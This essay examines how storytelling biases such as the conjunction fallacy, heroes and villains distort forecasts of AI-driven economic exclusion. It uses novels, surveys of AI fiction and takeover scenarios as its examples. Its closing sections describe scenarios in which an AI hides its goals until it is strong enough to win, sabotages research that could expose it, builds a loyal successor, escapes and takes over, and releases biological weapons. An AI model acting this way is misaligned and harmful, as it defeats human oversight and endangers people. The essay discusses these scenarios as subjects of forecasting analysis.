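Storytellers also add causes and motives, which make a story seem more likely even though they make it less likely. Two events can never be more probable together than either is alone, because whenever both happen, each one happens. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) shows that people's judgements often break this rule.

In July 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and gave an average of 0.14%. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. Their average was 0.47%, although the two events together cannot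 be more likely than the suspension alone. Students made a similar error about a flood that would drown more than a thousand people. One group put the probability of such a flood somewhere in North America at 2.2%, while another put the probability of one caused by a Californian earthquake at 3.1%.

Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments shows how a motive can make a crime seem likelier. Students read about a secretive importer under police investigation and ranked what the police might conclude. One group's options included that he had killed an employee, and 23% ranked this as likelier than his being a drug addict. For another group, the option said he had killed the employee to stop him talking to the police, and 50% ranked it as likelier than addiction. A man can kill an employee for many reasons, so the version with the motive must be less probable. Tversky and Kahneman had seen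 the same pattern in similar problems when the motive was plausible but not obvious. Screenwriters look for motives of this kind, and it seems reasonable to expect that mass dismissals will feel likelier once a chief executive has a reason to want them.

Tversky and Kahneman wrote that the mental shortcut behind these errors, judging probability by how well something fits a familiar pattern, "generally favors outcomes that make good stories".

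Yudkowsky describes a later experiment in which the error affected what people would pay. Business students about to travel to Bangkok said how much they would pay for terrorism insurance. On average, they offered $17.19 for cover on only the flight back to the United States, $13.90 for cover on both flights, and $7.44 for cover on the whole trip. They offered the least for the broadest cover, presumably because a bomb on a particular plane is easier to imagine than an unspecified attack.

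Long plots suffer most from this arithmetic. The insurance film about Maureen Pike needs at least five things to happen:

1. The company buys a system that can do the clerks' work.
2. The chief executive dismisses everyone at once.
3. A clerk finds proof of wrongdoing.
4. The shareholders believe her.
5. The company restores the jobs.

If each of the five steps has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the probability of the whole plot is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%, even though a viewer might accept every scene as it comes. The 80% is invented and is much too high for some of these steps.

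The same arithmetic applies to the gradual story, though its supporters don't always mention this. That story also has about five steps, from firms cutting costs to people finding that they can't reverse the change. If each step has a probability of 80%, the whole chain again has a probability of about 33%. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario isn't more probable merely because it is dull.

A looser claim has the advantage of being more probable. According to Yudkowsky, people tend to overestimate the chance that seven events, each 90% likely, will all happen, and to underestimate the chance that at least one of seven events, each 10% likely, will happen. If the events are independent, the chances are about 48% and 52%. "People gradually lose most of their economic influence, by one route or another" is a claim of the second kind. It has no plot, so it makes a poor story, but it is more probable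 than any particular route to the same result.

One objection to these experiments is that extra detail can teach people something. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay *Burdensome Details* argued that an analyst who hadn't thought of an invasion of Poland learns from the longer question how a diplomatic break could come about, and can rationally give a higher figure. On this view, the analysts who saw the short version lacked imagination but made no logical mistake. The objection has some force for the Istanbul result, because the two groups contained different people and nobody contradicted themselves. It doesn't explain the result of a betting game in which Tversky and Kahneman showed students two sequences of dice rolls side by side, where the longer sequence was the shorter one with an extra roll at the front. The longer sequence could never be the better bet, but 65% of those playing for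 real money chose it. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to provoke errors, and they say the results don't show how common such errors are in daily life.

They also found a partial remedy. When students were asked what percentage of men had suffered a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had suffered one, 65% gave the second group the higher figure. Only 25% did so when asked how many of a hundred men fell into each group. It may therefore be better to imagine a hundred possible futures and count how many include a given event than to picture one future vividly.

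### How much to correct

Good-story bias is a reason to discount scenarios with heroes, villains and last battles, but not a reason to discount sudden change. Critics of dramatic fiction sometimes cite it as grounds for expecting slow change, yet Bostrom's own example of a neglected scenario is extremely sudden. Films leave it out because nobody gets to fight. An economic equivalent would be a single quarter in which every insurer installs the same software and offers its clerks generous payoffs, which they accept. The change would be sudden but would lack the conflict that a film needs.

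To account for this, the invented example can keep its 60 gradual futures but divide the 40 sudden ones into 30 without a struggle and 10 with one. If writers tell nine in ten of the futures with a struggle and one in ten of the rest, the audience hears 6 gradual stories, 3 sudden ones without a struggle and 9 sudden ones with one, so half the stories it hears involve a struggle. Gradual stories still outnumber sudden ones without a struggle by two to one, which matches the true ratio. A viewer who blames suddenness for the whole distortion, and so divides the number of sudden stories by nine, will put the probability of gradual exclusion at about 82%, when the true figure is 60%.

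Bostrom doesn't say how large the correction should be, and the answer depends heavily on a number that nobody has. This is what happens to a person who starts at the felt 14% from the first example and guesses how much more readily writers tell sudden stories:

| Guess | Corrected probability of gradual exclusion |
|---|---|
| Equally readily | 14% |
| 3 times | 33% |
| 9 times | 60% |
| 20 times | 77% |
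| 40 times | 87% |

Counting the real stories a particular person has absorbed would narrow the range, but nobody can do that. A commenter on *Conjunction Fallacy*, on the forum LessWrong, raised the same difficulty about detail. Knowing that a less detailed scenario would have received a lower estimate doesn't tell a forecaster how far to adjust, or even which estimate is wrong.

Some people have already corrected for this bias. If a reader of Bostrom has corrected to 60%, then meets the argument again and applies the factor of nine to the odds a second time, the estimate rises to 93%. Such overshooting seems most likely among people who often discuss these biases, since they hear the warning most and may start to treat dullness as a sign of truth.

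In *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2024) applied the argument to forecasters. He compared their scenarios with *The Imitation Game*, in which Alan Turing has a sudden idea in a bar and breaks the German codes with a team of about six. In reality, thousands of people worked on British codebreaking and improved their methods over months. Lee saw the same simplification in predictions that a single AI system will reach general intelligence, rapidly improve itself and take over the world. He took their resemblance to a film script as a bad sign, though he thought it silly to dismiss them as science fiction.

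The resemblance is a bad sign only for people who believe the prediction because it feels right. It doesn't weaken any reasons given for the prediction. Lee seems to have accepted this, because he also argued from facts about the industry, such as Meta crediting 736 people for its Llama 3.1 models, compared with about 170 for the previous generation.

Recent forecasts show that a blanket preference for dull predictions can lead to error. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that almost everyone had expected too little. In December 2024, the median AI researcher in a survey of more than a thousand expected AI to solve one of the hardest open mathematical problems, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026,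 and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. *AI 2027*, a scenario with an unusually fast and dramatic takeoff, was among the most accurate forecasts, since events have moved at 70% to 90% of its pace. Anyone who had considered it less likely because it read like a thriller would have made their own forecast less accurate.

The dull prediction has been more accurate about the economy. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on output or employment by now, and there haven't been any. Eighteen months is a short time, though. A scenario can also be right about the speed of technical progress even if it is wrong about who the heroes and villains are.

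### What readers can still learn from fiction

Defenders of fiction on the same forums mostly accept that stories are poor evidence. Wei Dai (2010), in *Fictional Evidence vs. Fictional Insight*, argues that stories can still provide insight, mainly in the form of a hypothesis that a reader had never considered and should have taken seriously. A perfect reasoner would not need such insights because it would already have thought of every possibility, but people have limited time and imagination.

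The formula helps to show why this is a good reply to the selection argument. Someone who has never thought of gradual exclusion in effect gives it a probability of zero, and multiplying zero by nine still gives zero. A correction can work only once the person has the idea, and they may get it from a story. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's essay, one contributor made the related point that people who read no science fiction tend to imagine the future as the present with silver jumpsuits and jetpacks, because they have met only one scenario while a regular reader has met a hundred.

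A commenter on Wei Dai's post objected that storytelling is still the wrong tool. In a sane world, the commenter wrote, people would get ideas about the future from serious analysis of what could happen, not from whatever setting suited an entertaining plot. The other person in the exchange agreed, but had pointed out that most people would never have met certain ideas if they had waited for serious studies. Another reader said that George Orwell's *1984* had seemed to offer an amazingly useful new perspective but, in retrospect, had made them too paranoid.

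*The Matrix* is also useful shorthand. One reader of the original essay compared mentioning the film to lossy compression, which shrinks a digital picture by discarding some of its data. The reference conveys the idea of living in a simulated world within seconds, but it also makes the listener think of the war, the pods and the leather coats. The reader had underestimated how much of this unrelated detail came across and planned to be more careful.

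*Learning from counterfactuals* (2020) contains a more personal defence. Readers have real reactions to invented events, so someone who finds a fictional future unbearable has learned something about what they value. A commenter replied that the reaction usually depends on causes the author made up. If a novelist wrongly believes that some policy brings happiness, and writes a moving book in which it does, the reader finishes the book in favour of the policy. Maureen's film works in the same way. An audience that cheers when she reads out the file has learned, correctly, that it cares about the clerks, but may also have picked up the idea that exposing the chief executive brings the jobs back.

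## The view that fiction can show slow exclusion

A defender of fiction could reply that Maureen's film is just a bad film. A writer doesn't have to give a clerk an incriminating file, and several writers have described people losing their place in an economy without that device. John Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath* (1939) is about tenant farmers who lose their homes when landowners switch to tractors. In Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano* (1952), machines have taken over most American jobs. Marshall Brain's *Manna* is a novella about software that begins by managing a burger restaurant, and William Gibson's *The Peripheral* (2014) describes a forty-year collapse with dozens of causes.

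Each of these books has at least one passage that handles slow change very well, but each also returns at some point to a hero, a villain or a dramatic break. Those returns are as informative as the good passages.

### Steinbeck's tenants

Chapter Four of *The Grapes of Wrath* ends with Tom Joad coming over a hill to see that his family's house is empty. Steinbeck then spends Chapter Five on unnamed landowners and tenants, where most novelists would have Tom find out what happened. Critics call such a chapter an interchapter, because it interrupts the main story to describe what is happening to everybody else. The owners' representatives drive from farm to farm and explain through their car windows that one man on a tractor can replace twelve or fourteen families.

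Some of the owners' men are kind, some are angry and some are cold, but none admits to having decided anything. "It's not us, it's the bank," they tell the tenants. They describe the bank as a monster that must have profits all the time and dies when it stops growing. They say that men made it and that every man in it hates what it does, but that they can't control it. A tenant objects that a bank is only made of men.

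Later, a tenant tries to work out whom to shoot. The tractor driver is a neighbour's son who took the job because it pays three dollars a day and he has children to feed. The tenant points out that nearly a hundred people will be forced onto the road so that the driver can earn those three dollars. He says he can't think about that. He adds that he will plough through the yard after lunch and might earn a little extra if he knocks the house in.

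When the tenant threatens the driver with a rifle, the driver replies that another man would be on the tractor long before the tenant was hanged. His orders come from somebody who takes orders from the bank. The bank has a president and a board of directors, but the driver has heard that it gets orders from the East to make the land show a profit or close. When the tenant asks, "Who can we shoot?", the driver thinks there may be nobody.

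Steinbeck's scene is very close to the test for structural risk that Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote eighty years later. Removing the driver would leave the family in the same danger, and so would removing the man above him. But Steinbeck doesn't use this to excuse anyone. Some of the owners' men worship the mathematics behind the evictions because it saves them from thinking or feeling, and somebody did offer the driver money for wrecking houses. The tenant finally decides that men made his trouble and can change it, unlike lightning or an earthquake. That seems a better response than hunting for a culprit or giving up because there isn't one.

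Steinbeck also gets the timing right. These families lost ownership of their land years before anybody told them to leave or a tractor arrived. The grandfather had taken the land from Native Americans by force, the father borrowed a little money after a bad year, and eventually the bank owned the farm. The family stayed on for a share of the crop, planting and harvesting much as before.

The chapter then reaches a dramatic break, when the tractor catches the corner of the house and wrenches it off its foundations while the family watches. The scene is fair, since an eviction happens on a particular date even when the debt behind it built up over decades. But most readers will probably remember the house better than the loan. A novelist writing about the insurer's clerks would have no comparable event to show.

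Outside the interchapters, the novel returns to a protagonist's story by following the Joads. San José State University's account of it describes Tom's last speech as turning him into a symbol of sacrifice, who carries on a former preacher's mission of uniting the migrant workers. In effect, Steinbeck uses the unnamed people in the interchapters to explain the economy and the Joads to give readers someone to care about for several hundred pages. Probably not many people would have read a whole novel of interchapters.

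### The engineers of Ilium

Vonnegut tells his story from the point of view of the people who replaced workers with machines. Paul Proteus manages the Ilium Works, an automated factory in New York State. Managers, engineers and civil servants live on one side of the river and almost everybody else lives on the other. If someone blew up the bridge between the two sides, few people's daily routines would change.

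The scene that best captures gradual exclusion is about a page long. Some thirteen years earlier, Paul and two other young engineers had recorded the movements of a machine shop's best machinist, Rudy Hertz, on tape. Rudy didn't quite understand the equipment, but he was proud that they had picked him out of thousands of machinists, and afterwards they took him across the street for a beer. The tape now controls fifty lathes. Paul can use it to produce one shaft or a thousand, and he supposes that Rudy is either dead or senile.

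In the machine shop scene, nobody means any harm and the man with the most to lose enjoys his afternoon, which is a believable picture of how exclusion might feel while it is happening. Vonnegut had seen something similar in 1949 while working at General Electric, which was using a computer-controlled milling machine to cut rotors for jet engines. In a 1973 interview with *Playboy*, he said that letting a little box make all the decisions "wasn't a vicious thing to do", although it was too bad for people who got their dignity from their jobs.

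The novel has no villain in the usual sense. EPICAC, a computer in Carlsbad Caverns, calculates how many refrigerators the economy can absorb, but it isn't plotting against anyone. Paul's rivals are petty and his superiors are pompous, but replacing them all with nicer people would not stop the machines.

Vonnegut is less successful at showing exclusion happen slowly. Nearly all the automation takes place before the first page, during a war in which the workers went off to fight and the managers found they could do without them. The returning workers rioted, and the authorities jailed thousands of people under laws against sabotage. Because Vonnegut ties the change to a specific time and emergency, a reader could reasonably conclude that the workers would have kept their jobs without the war.

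The revolt comes at the end. A secret group, the Ghost Shirt Society, makes Paul its figurehead. Its leaders plan to seize about a dozen targets in Ilium with little bloodshed and then put human beings back in charge of the machines. The crowd ignores them and wrecks nearly everything, including the sewage plant. Uprisings fail in New York, Chicago, Boston and several other cities. Within a day, a robot helicopter broadcasts an order for the people of Ilium to hand over their leaders or spend six months under blockade.

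Vonnegut uses the convention and then makes fun of it. The next morning the leaders find an excited crowd at the ruined railway station, gathered around a vending machine for Orange-O, a drink almost nobody can stomach. Two men are repairing it. One was desperately unhappy before the revolt, and Paul supposes he is happy now because his hands are busy with the work he likes best, "replacing men like himself with machines". A boy is searching the wreckage for a motor for a gadget that will play the drums. As the leaders go to surrender, one says that this isn't the end and that nothing ever is.

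Freytag would have hated this ending, because he insisted that the final catastrophe must end the action completely. Vonnegut's battle settles nothing, and the excluded people start rebuilding the machines that excluded them because they enjoy the work. It's hard to beat as a comment on how automation spreads. Still, Vonnegut evidently felt he needed the battle, since he gave much of his ending to explosions. Without it, he would have had a novel about a bored manager.

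### A narrator who liked the headset

*Manna* covers the slow part of exclusion more fully than the other three. The narrator, Jacob, is fifteen when the restaurant where he works installs a program that tells each employee what to do through a headset. Over the next few years, as Brain describes it, each new version of the software does a little more:

1. The first version assigns tasks one at a time, such as emptying a bin or mopping a floor.
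2. The second phones and emails employees to remind them of their shifts, and calls in replacements for people who don't turn up.
3. The third can fire people.
4. The fourth negotiates with other companies' software and compares the time each employee takes with the industry average.

The restaurant chain cuts more than 3,000 of its better-paid staff, mainly managers and their assistants, and saves nearly $100 million a year. Other companies install the software because they have to compete. Soon the systems exchange records of employees' performance, so a person who has lost one job can't easily get another. Wages fall to the legal minimum because anyone who quits can only apply to another company with the same software. Brain's story doesn't need a conspiracy, since the companies want clean toilets and lower costs and the customers are pleased with both.

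Jacob likes the headset because it makes a dull job easier and the software never shouts at him. His father is horrified, calls him a piece of a robot, and asks whether he knows what will happen if this spreads. Jacob says he doesn't know and that his break ends in two minutes.

Brain anticipates the criticism that films teach people to look out for the wrong thing. Hardly anyone in the story thinks of Manna as a robot, because it runs on an ordinary PC and people expect a robot to look like C-3PO, the android in *Star Wars*. They watch for the kind of robot they have seen in films while a scheduling program takes over their working lives.

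Jacob becomes a teacher and then an administrator, and jobs in education last longer than those in most fields. By the time he loses his, all of his relatives are in welfare housing. On a Friday afternoon the software fires him and checks his bank balance, and two robots put him on a bus to a windowless block where he will share a five-by-ten-foot room. His roommate, Burt, reminds him that about fifty years earlier, when Jacob was splashing in his parents' swimming pool, billions of people were living in poverty and he hadn't thought about them either. A narrator who notices late is useful because he has had all the information the reader has had, so a reader who found the first chapter funny has made the same mistake as Jacob.

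His Friday is realistic enough. One person's exclusion can have a date even if the economy's transformation took half a century, and novelists can reasonably describe the day somebody loses a job. But a story distorts the transformation when it treats a personal date as the date of the whole change. Brain does this in his first paragraph, where Jacob, looking back as an old man, announces that the robotic takeover started in Cary, North Carolina, on 17 May, "a pivotal moment in human history". Nobody in the restaurant could have known that at the time. Looking back allows a writer to cover decades in a few pages, but a narrator who knows how the change turned out will tend to pick one moment as its start.

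Halfway through the story, Brain brings back the villain. In the early chapters, competition explains almost everything, and the chain's founder, Joe Garcia, is a minor figure who keeps giving himself raises. By the fourth chapter, the rich control the army, the police and the ballot. Cameras and robot guards have made riots impossible, and people suspect that someone is putting contraceptives in the river. Some of this could follow from the earlier chapters, because a government that no longer needs its citizens' work has less reason to listen to them. But the reader now has a group of people to blame, and the companies that copied the software to survive have dropped out of the story.

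Then two well-dressed women appear in Jacob's room. Years before, his father had bought him two shares in a project run by Eric Renson, an American programmer who had seen where Manna was leading. Brain writes that Renson sold a billion shares at $1,000 each and used the trillion dollars to buy land in Australia, along with mines and factories. Robots there do all the work, and every resident receives an equal income of a thousand credits a week. Jacob signs a sheet of paper and leaves the same day, taking Burt with him on the second share.

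Brain uses the rescue to show that the machines that imprison people under one system of ownership could support them comfortably under another, which describing the welfare blocks alone wouldn't do. But as an account of how excluded people might regain their position, the rescue resembles Maureen's file. One far-sighted man solves the problem, and the hero is free by the evening. People whose fathers didn't buy shares and who have no friend with a spare one stay in the welfare blocks.

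### Gibson's jackpot

Gibson's catastrophe, the "jackpot", has no culprit or date. Wilf Netherton, who lives in twenty-second-century London, describes it to Flynne Fisher, a young woman in rural America some seventy years earlier. His description, quoted at length in Ploughshares' *Facing the Jackpot with William Gibson*, reads almost like a reply to the critics of dramatic form. Wilf calls the jackpot multicausal and "more a climate than an event". He says it was unlike apocalypse stories, in which one big thing happens and then everybody runs around with guns.

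Droughts, crop failures, vanishing species, failing antibiotics and several diseases combined to kill 80% of the human population over forty years. The diseases were historic events in themselves, but they never amounted to one great pandemic. The survivors gained cleaner energy and better medicines, and the rich got richer because there were fewer people to own things. At a constant rate, those deaths would shrink the population by about 4% a year. The insurer in the earlier example loses its clerks faster, at 5.6% a year.

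The jackpot is an ecological disaster, so it supports the defence of fiction only by analogy. But Gibson depicts economic exclusion alongside it. Jobs are scarce where Flynne lives, and most of the local economy consists of making illegal drugs. She earns what she can by assembling products at a 3D-printing shop. After hearing about the jackpot, she tells a friend that the conversation was either terrifying or "sort of how I'd always figured things are". Her reaction is plausible, since someone who has lived with decline for years might well find a full description of it both shocking and unsurprising.

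The rest of the book is more conventional. Flynne witnesses a murder, and the plot follows the search for the person behind it. Wilf's contemporaries interfere in her time by rigging a lottery and manipulating financial exchanges, and their help may allow her version of history to avoid the jackpot. Promotional copy calls *The Peripheral* a "fast-paced sci-fi thriller". Wilf scorns stories about people with guns, but Flynne used to be a combat scout in an online game and her brother is a veteran of an elite Marine unit.

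The essayist in Ploughshares reread the novel after the 2016 American election, hoping to feel something about the future other than terror, but it didn't help much. Flynne hears that most of humanity is going to die and keeps moving, and the short chapters, constantly switching between two points of view, leave no time for anyone's grief. The essayist was happier with *Pattern Recognition*, an earlier and slower Gibson novel about a woman mourning her father. This suggests a weakness of the thriller that has little to do with accuracy, which is that readers can learn from Wilf that the collapse was slow without ever experiencing that slowness.

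### What the writers did with the conventions

| Work | Protagonist | Villain | Turning point |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Grapes of Wrath* | None in Chapter Five; Tom Joad and his family in the main story | None that the tenant can find, although the owners' men blame a "monster" | The tractor wrecks the house, years after the bank took the land |
| *Player Piano* | A manager who helped to automate the factory | None | A war before the book opens; later, a revolt that changes nothing |
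| *Manna* | An ordinary employee who notices late | Competition at first, then the rich | 17 May, then the rescue |
| *The Peripheral* | A resourceful young woman | None for the jackpot; a murderer for the plot | None for the jackpot; help from the future for the heroine |

The villain seems to be the easiest of the three to do without. All four writers do so for long stretches, and one of the best scenes in Steinbeck's novel comes from a man's failure to find a villain. The protagonist is much harder to drop. Steinbeck does it for one chapter at a time, and the others never try.

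Several of these techniques would work for the insurer's clerks. An interchapter could move through the 200 offices and let each manager give a reasonable explanation for why one vacancy can wait until spring. Maureen could be a late noticer, an experienced clerk who helps to train the software and gets a small bonus for it, much as Rudy Hertz got a beer. Or her daughter, at sixty, could tell the story and remember that she was the last person under thirty to join the office, though nobody mentioned it at the time.

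In three of the four books, however, the slow change is either over before the story begins or summarized by a character. Steinbeck's tenant covers three generations of debt in a few sentences, Vonnegut's workers lost their jobs in a war that ended ten years before the story, and Wilf summarizes forty years of the jackpot. Ghosh complained that climate novels open after the disaster, and these books, though good, do the same. Only Brain takes the reader through the change from one version of the software to the next, and as a result his second chapter reads more like a briefing than a story.

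The defence succeeds up to a point. A novelist can tell readers that exclusion was slow and that no one person caused it, and can make one moment of it unforgettable. It is harder to make readers live through twenty years of it, and none of the writers discussed here quite did so.

### How typical these works are

A critic could just as easily pick four stories about robot uprisings, and would have far more to choose from. Finding out what stories usually contain requires a large sample of them and a consistent way to classify them.

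The best-known attempt is Cave and Dihal's *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019). They surveyed 300 works and sorted what people imagine about AI into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
| Gratification: AI that fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people becoming redundant to each other |
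| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turning against people |

Cave and Dihal count obsolescence, the fear closest to economic exclusion, among their four basic fears, so writers have hardly ignored the subject. They pair it with the hope of ease because the same machines can bring either, depending on who controls them. *Manna* illustrates this pairing almost perfectly, with obsolescence in America and ease in Australia.

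Their categories describe what people want or dread from AI, but not how quickly it arrives. The film about Maureen and an accurate novel about unfilled vacancies would both count as stories of obsolescence. The 300 works also include nonfiction, so they aren't a sample of stories alone.

Specialists have described a similar pattern. Twenty-five scholars from fields including computing, literature and media studies gave interviews in the summer of 2020 about which stories dominate public discussion of AI and which are missing. They thought the dominant stories alternated between presenting AI as a threat and as the solution to everything. They often brought up superintelligence, robots with bodies and the big technology companies, and mentioned job losses less often. They wanted more stories about what ordinary people might hope for from AI in everyday life. Such stories tend to get less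 attention because they are less sensational and so bring in less advertising money.

One of the scientists suggested checking any story about AI by replacing the word "AI" with "software" and seeing whether the story still makes sense. The first chapters of *Manna* pass easily, but *The Terminator* fails because software would have to travel back in time to kill a waitress.

Those interviews included no count of stories, and the participants already knew the standard criticisms of science fiction because they had written some of them. The Royal Society's workshop findings have the same weakness.

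In *Science Fiction Predictions of AI*, Yu (2026) divided the real development of AI into fifteen features, scored well-known stories out of five on each, and ranked them. Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) came first, with full marks for economics. In it, a company sells digital creatures whose owners raise them over many years. The company collapses, the creatures' virtual world becomes outdated, and two of the people who raised them look for money to keep them running. The novella portrays gradual exclusion well and without a villain, though the creatures, rather than humans, lose their place in the market.

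Yu's "sequence & pace" feature, on which the four highest-ranked works scored only two or three points, covers the order and speed in which AI gained its abilities. Yu scores economics and social change separately, with no points for how fast the economy changed or whether anyone noticed. The scores are also one person's judgements about famous works. If audiences prefer dramatic stories, a list of famous works will contain too many of them.

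None of these three attempts coded the speed or visibility of economic change, so the common belief that slow stories are rare has little support beyond people's impressions. AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI safety, makes much the same point as Bostrom about dangers too dull for the screen, but it doesn't offer a count either.

Somebody could do the counting. For each story, a researcher would need to record:

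- how many years people take to lose their place in the economy
- how much of that period the audience sees, and how much it only hears about
- which characters notice, and when
- whether removing one person would have prevented it

*The Peripheral* would score forty years on the first of these measures and little more than a conversation on the second. The last measure would need careful coders, because a film can have both a monster and a structural cause. AISafety.info mentions people who defend *The Terminator* partly because they think competition makes the rise of Skynet hard to avoid. A coder who looked only for heroes and villains would miss that cause, as most of the audience may have.

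### The technology villains of 2026

Visible villains were prominent in films in 2026. *How Movies About Tech Turned Dystopian* (Chow, 2026), published in November, describes a "slew of movies about tech villains" that could harm the tech industry's AI ambitions or backfire on Hollywood. Killer machines have appeared in films for much longer, a history NPR discussed in September in *The AI apocalypse feels closer than ever... Hollywood saw it coming* (Rivers, Nadworny et al., 2026).

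In a story about the economy, a technology executive is a better villain than a killer robot because executives do decide to replace staff. The head of a leading AI company also has far more influence over events than any of the insurer's 200 managers. A different person in that job might occasionally change the outcome, so it would be hasty to dismiss all such films as distortions.

Tufekci found the same difficulty in journalism about company founders. A nicer executive would face the same competitors and prices. *Manna* handles this better, at least at first. Brain gives the greedy Joe Garcia a few sentences and the software much more space, and he makes it clear that Garcia's rivals adopt the software because they would otherwise be left behind. A film could do the same if a studio were willing to give its most hateable character such a small part.

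### The objection that fiction doesn't forecast

Some people would find most of these complaints misguided because they think science fiction was never about the future. Yu quotes the novelist Ursula Le Guin: "Science fiction is not predictive; it is descriptive." On this view, a writer invents a future to describe people or the present, so checking the story against later events misses the point. Yu agrees with her but, out of curiosity, still ranks the stories by how well they predicted AI.

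The works discussed above mostly support Le Guin's view. Steinbeck described the evictions of his own decade. Vonnegut says in his foreword that his book is about "what could be", but he adds that in 1952 Americans' lives and freedom already depend largely on their managers and engineers. The headset in *Manna* exaggerates a kind of supervision that many fast-food workers would recognise.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Fiction* (2021), Isabella Hermann points out that science fiction tells dramatic stories to a human audience, so writers make their machines humanlike or independent whatever the real technology can do. She thinks these machines are best understood as metaphors for human and political problems. The distortion begins when people take the machines literally and then pay less attention to what governments and companies already do with AI, such as surveillance and discrimination.

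If fiction describes the present, novelists can't be faulted for failing to predict the future, but the form of their stories can still mislead. A film that uses a robot uprising as a metaphor for today's workplaces still suggests that somebody planned the harm and that winning a fight would end it. Similarly, if Steinbeck had blamed the evictions in *The Grapes of Wrath* on one wicked banker and had Tom Joad expose him in the last chapter, the novel would have misled its first readers about their own time without forecasting anything.

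Hermann's argument does change who is responsible for the error. A viewer who treats *The Matrix* as evidence about the future is misusing it, as Yudkowsky also complained, and its makers never asked anyone to do that. But they could easily have foreseen it, because audiences have few other vivid pictures of a machine-driven economy. A metaphor also doesn't work very well when nearly everyone takes it literally.

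Writers of scenario fiction, such as Critch and Russell, or Citrini Research with its fictional memo of February 2026, can't use this defence in any case, because they want to inform real decisions. If they add a culprit or a dramatic date to keep readers interested, they introduce an error into a forecast.

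## The view that a sudden or violent break is realistic

Some forecasters include a culprit and a date in their scenarios because they expect both. If they are right, a film about an uprising may be closer to the truth than a careful novel about unfilled vacancies. But people who expect a break disagree about its cause. Some think AI systems will learn to improve themselves and seize control within a few years. Others expect a long, slow change to end in a collapse, while Jedlička thinks people will fight back.

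### Fast takeover

The case for a fast takeover starts with a feedback loop. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson expected AI to develop over decades, like the Industrial Revolution, as many inventors built on each other's work. Yudkowsky thought an AI good enough at AI research would build a better AI, which would build a better one still. In Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, the critic Clara Collier writes that this process is supposed to end with a single system that exceeds all humans together in every mental ability.

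The speed of such a loop depends heavily on how long each doubling of an AI's research ability takes compared with the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the last. The doublings then take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and so on, and they all fit into two years, however many there are. If each takes nine-tenths as long as the last, they all fit into ten years. If each takes as long as the last, growth is steady and there is no explosion. These figures are invented, and real research would hit physical limits long before the doublings ran out, but they show why well-informed people can disagree so widely.

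*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, gives figures for the loop. In March 2027 a fictional American company, OpenBrain, runs 200,000 copies of a coding system, which together match 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times human speed. The company's research speeds up only fourfold, because extra programming helps less and less while other parts of the work become bottlenecks. That is still enough to produce superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at every mental task, by December.

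A second reason to expect an abrupt break is that an AI system might conceal its goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that engineers grow modern AI systems rather than design them, and so can't choose the systems' goals. A system with unwelcome goals would have good reason to behave well until it was strong enough to win. Tests on a weak system would therefore reveal little about a strong one, and humanity would get only one attempt at testing a system strong enough to win.

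In *AI 2027*, a system called Agent-4 behaves this way. It stays inside the company OpenBrain instead of escaping. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, explained why on episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026). An escaped AI would have few chips to run on and might get caught, whereas one that stays can use the company's computers and, before long, advise the government. So Agent-4 quietly sabotages some of the research that might expose it and builds a successor loyal to itself.

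AI 2027, the best-known scenario of fast takeover, includes a comfortable, almost unnoticed exclusion of people from the economy before the AI kills them. In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks evidence against an AI called Agent-4, and the public is furious, but a committee of officials and executives votes 6–4 to keep using it. That December is a time of "incredible optimism", with a booming economy and friendlier politics. The narrator remarks that it was probably the last month in which people could still have kept control of their future. Over the next two and a half years, people lose their jobs and mostly don't mind, because the government pays them generously, while managers go on pretending to manage. The AI releases its biological weapons in mid-2030.

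Lifland told AXRP that the writers hadn't thought much about the exact timing of the 2030 attack, although it would make an obvious climax for a film. He put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone below 50%. He also said that the blogger Scott Alexander had rewritten several drafts to make them more engaging, which is a reason to be wary of how convincing the details feel.

Yudkowsky and Soares rely on storytelling more openly. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* complains that nearly every chapter of their book opens with an allegory or is a story, and that one of its three parts is entirely a story about an AI named Sable. This is awkward for Yudkowsky, who warned readers in 2007 against treating fiction as evidence. Critics have also objected that the book barely defends the feedback loop, although Sable overnight gains the ability and desire to escape, and takes over the world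 within months. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think the danger depends on such a leap.

AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that a 40-minute video retelling Sable's story cut or simplified several plot points for lack of time. One was the pandemic near the end, which comes in several waves in the book.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of *AI 2027*, first moved his forecast dates later. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought his median date for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is the point at which a leading company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by August the project's dates had become slightly earlier still, but very fast takeoffs looked less likely. The forecasters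 had realised that a company needs time to train a new model before it can benefit from a better algorithm.

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) also drops a simplification by giving OpenBrain two strong rivals only a month behind, because several real companies were competing for the lead by early 2026.

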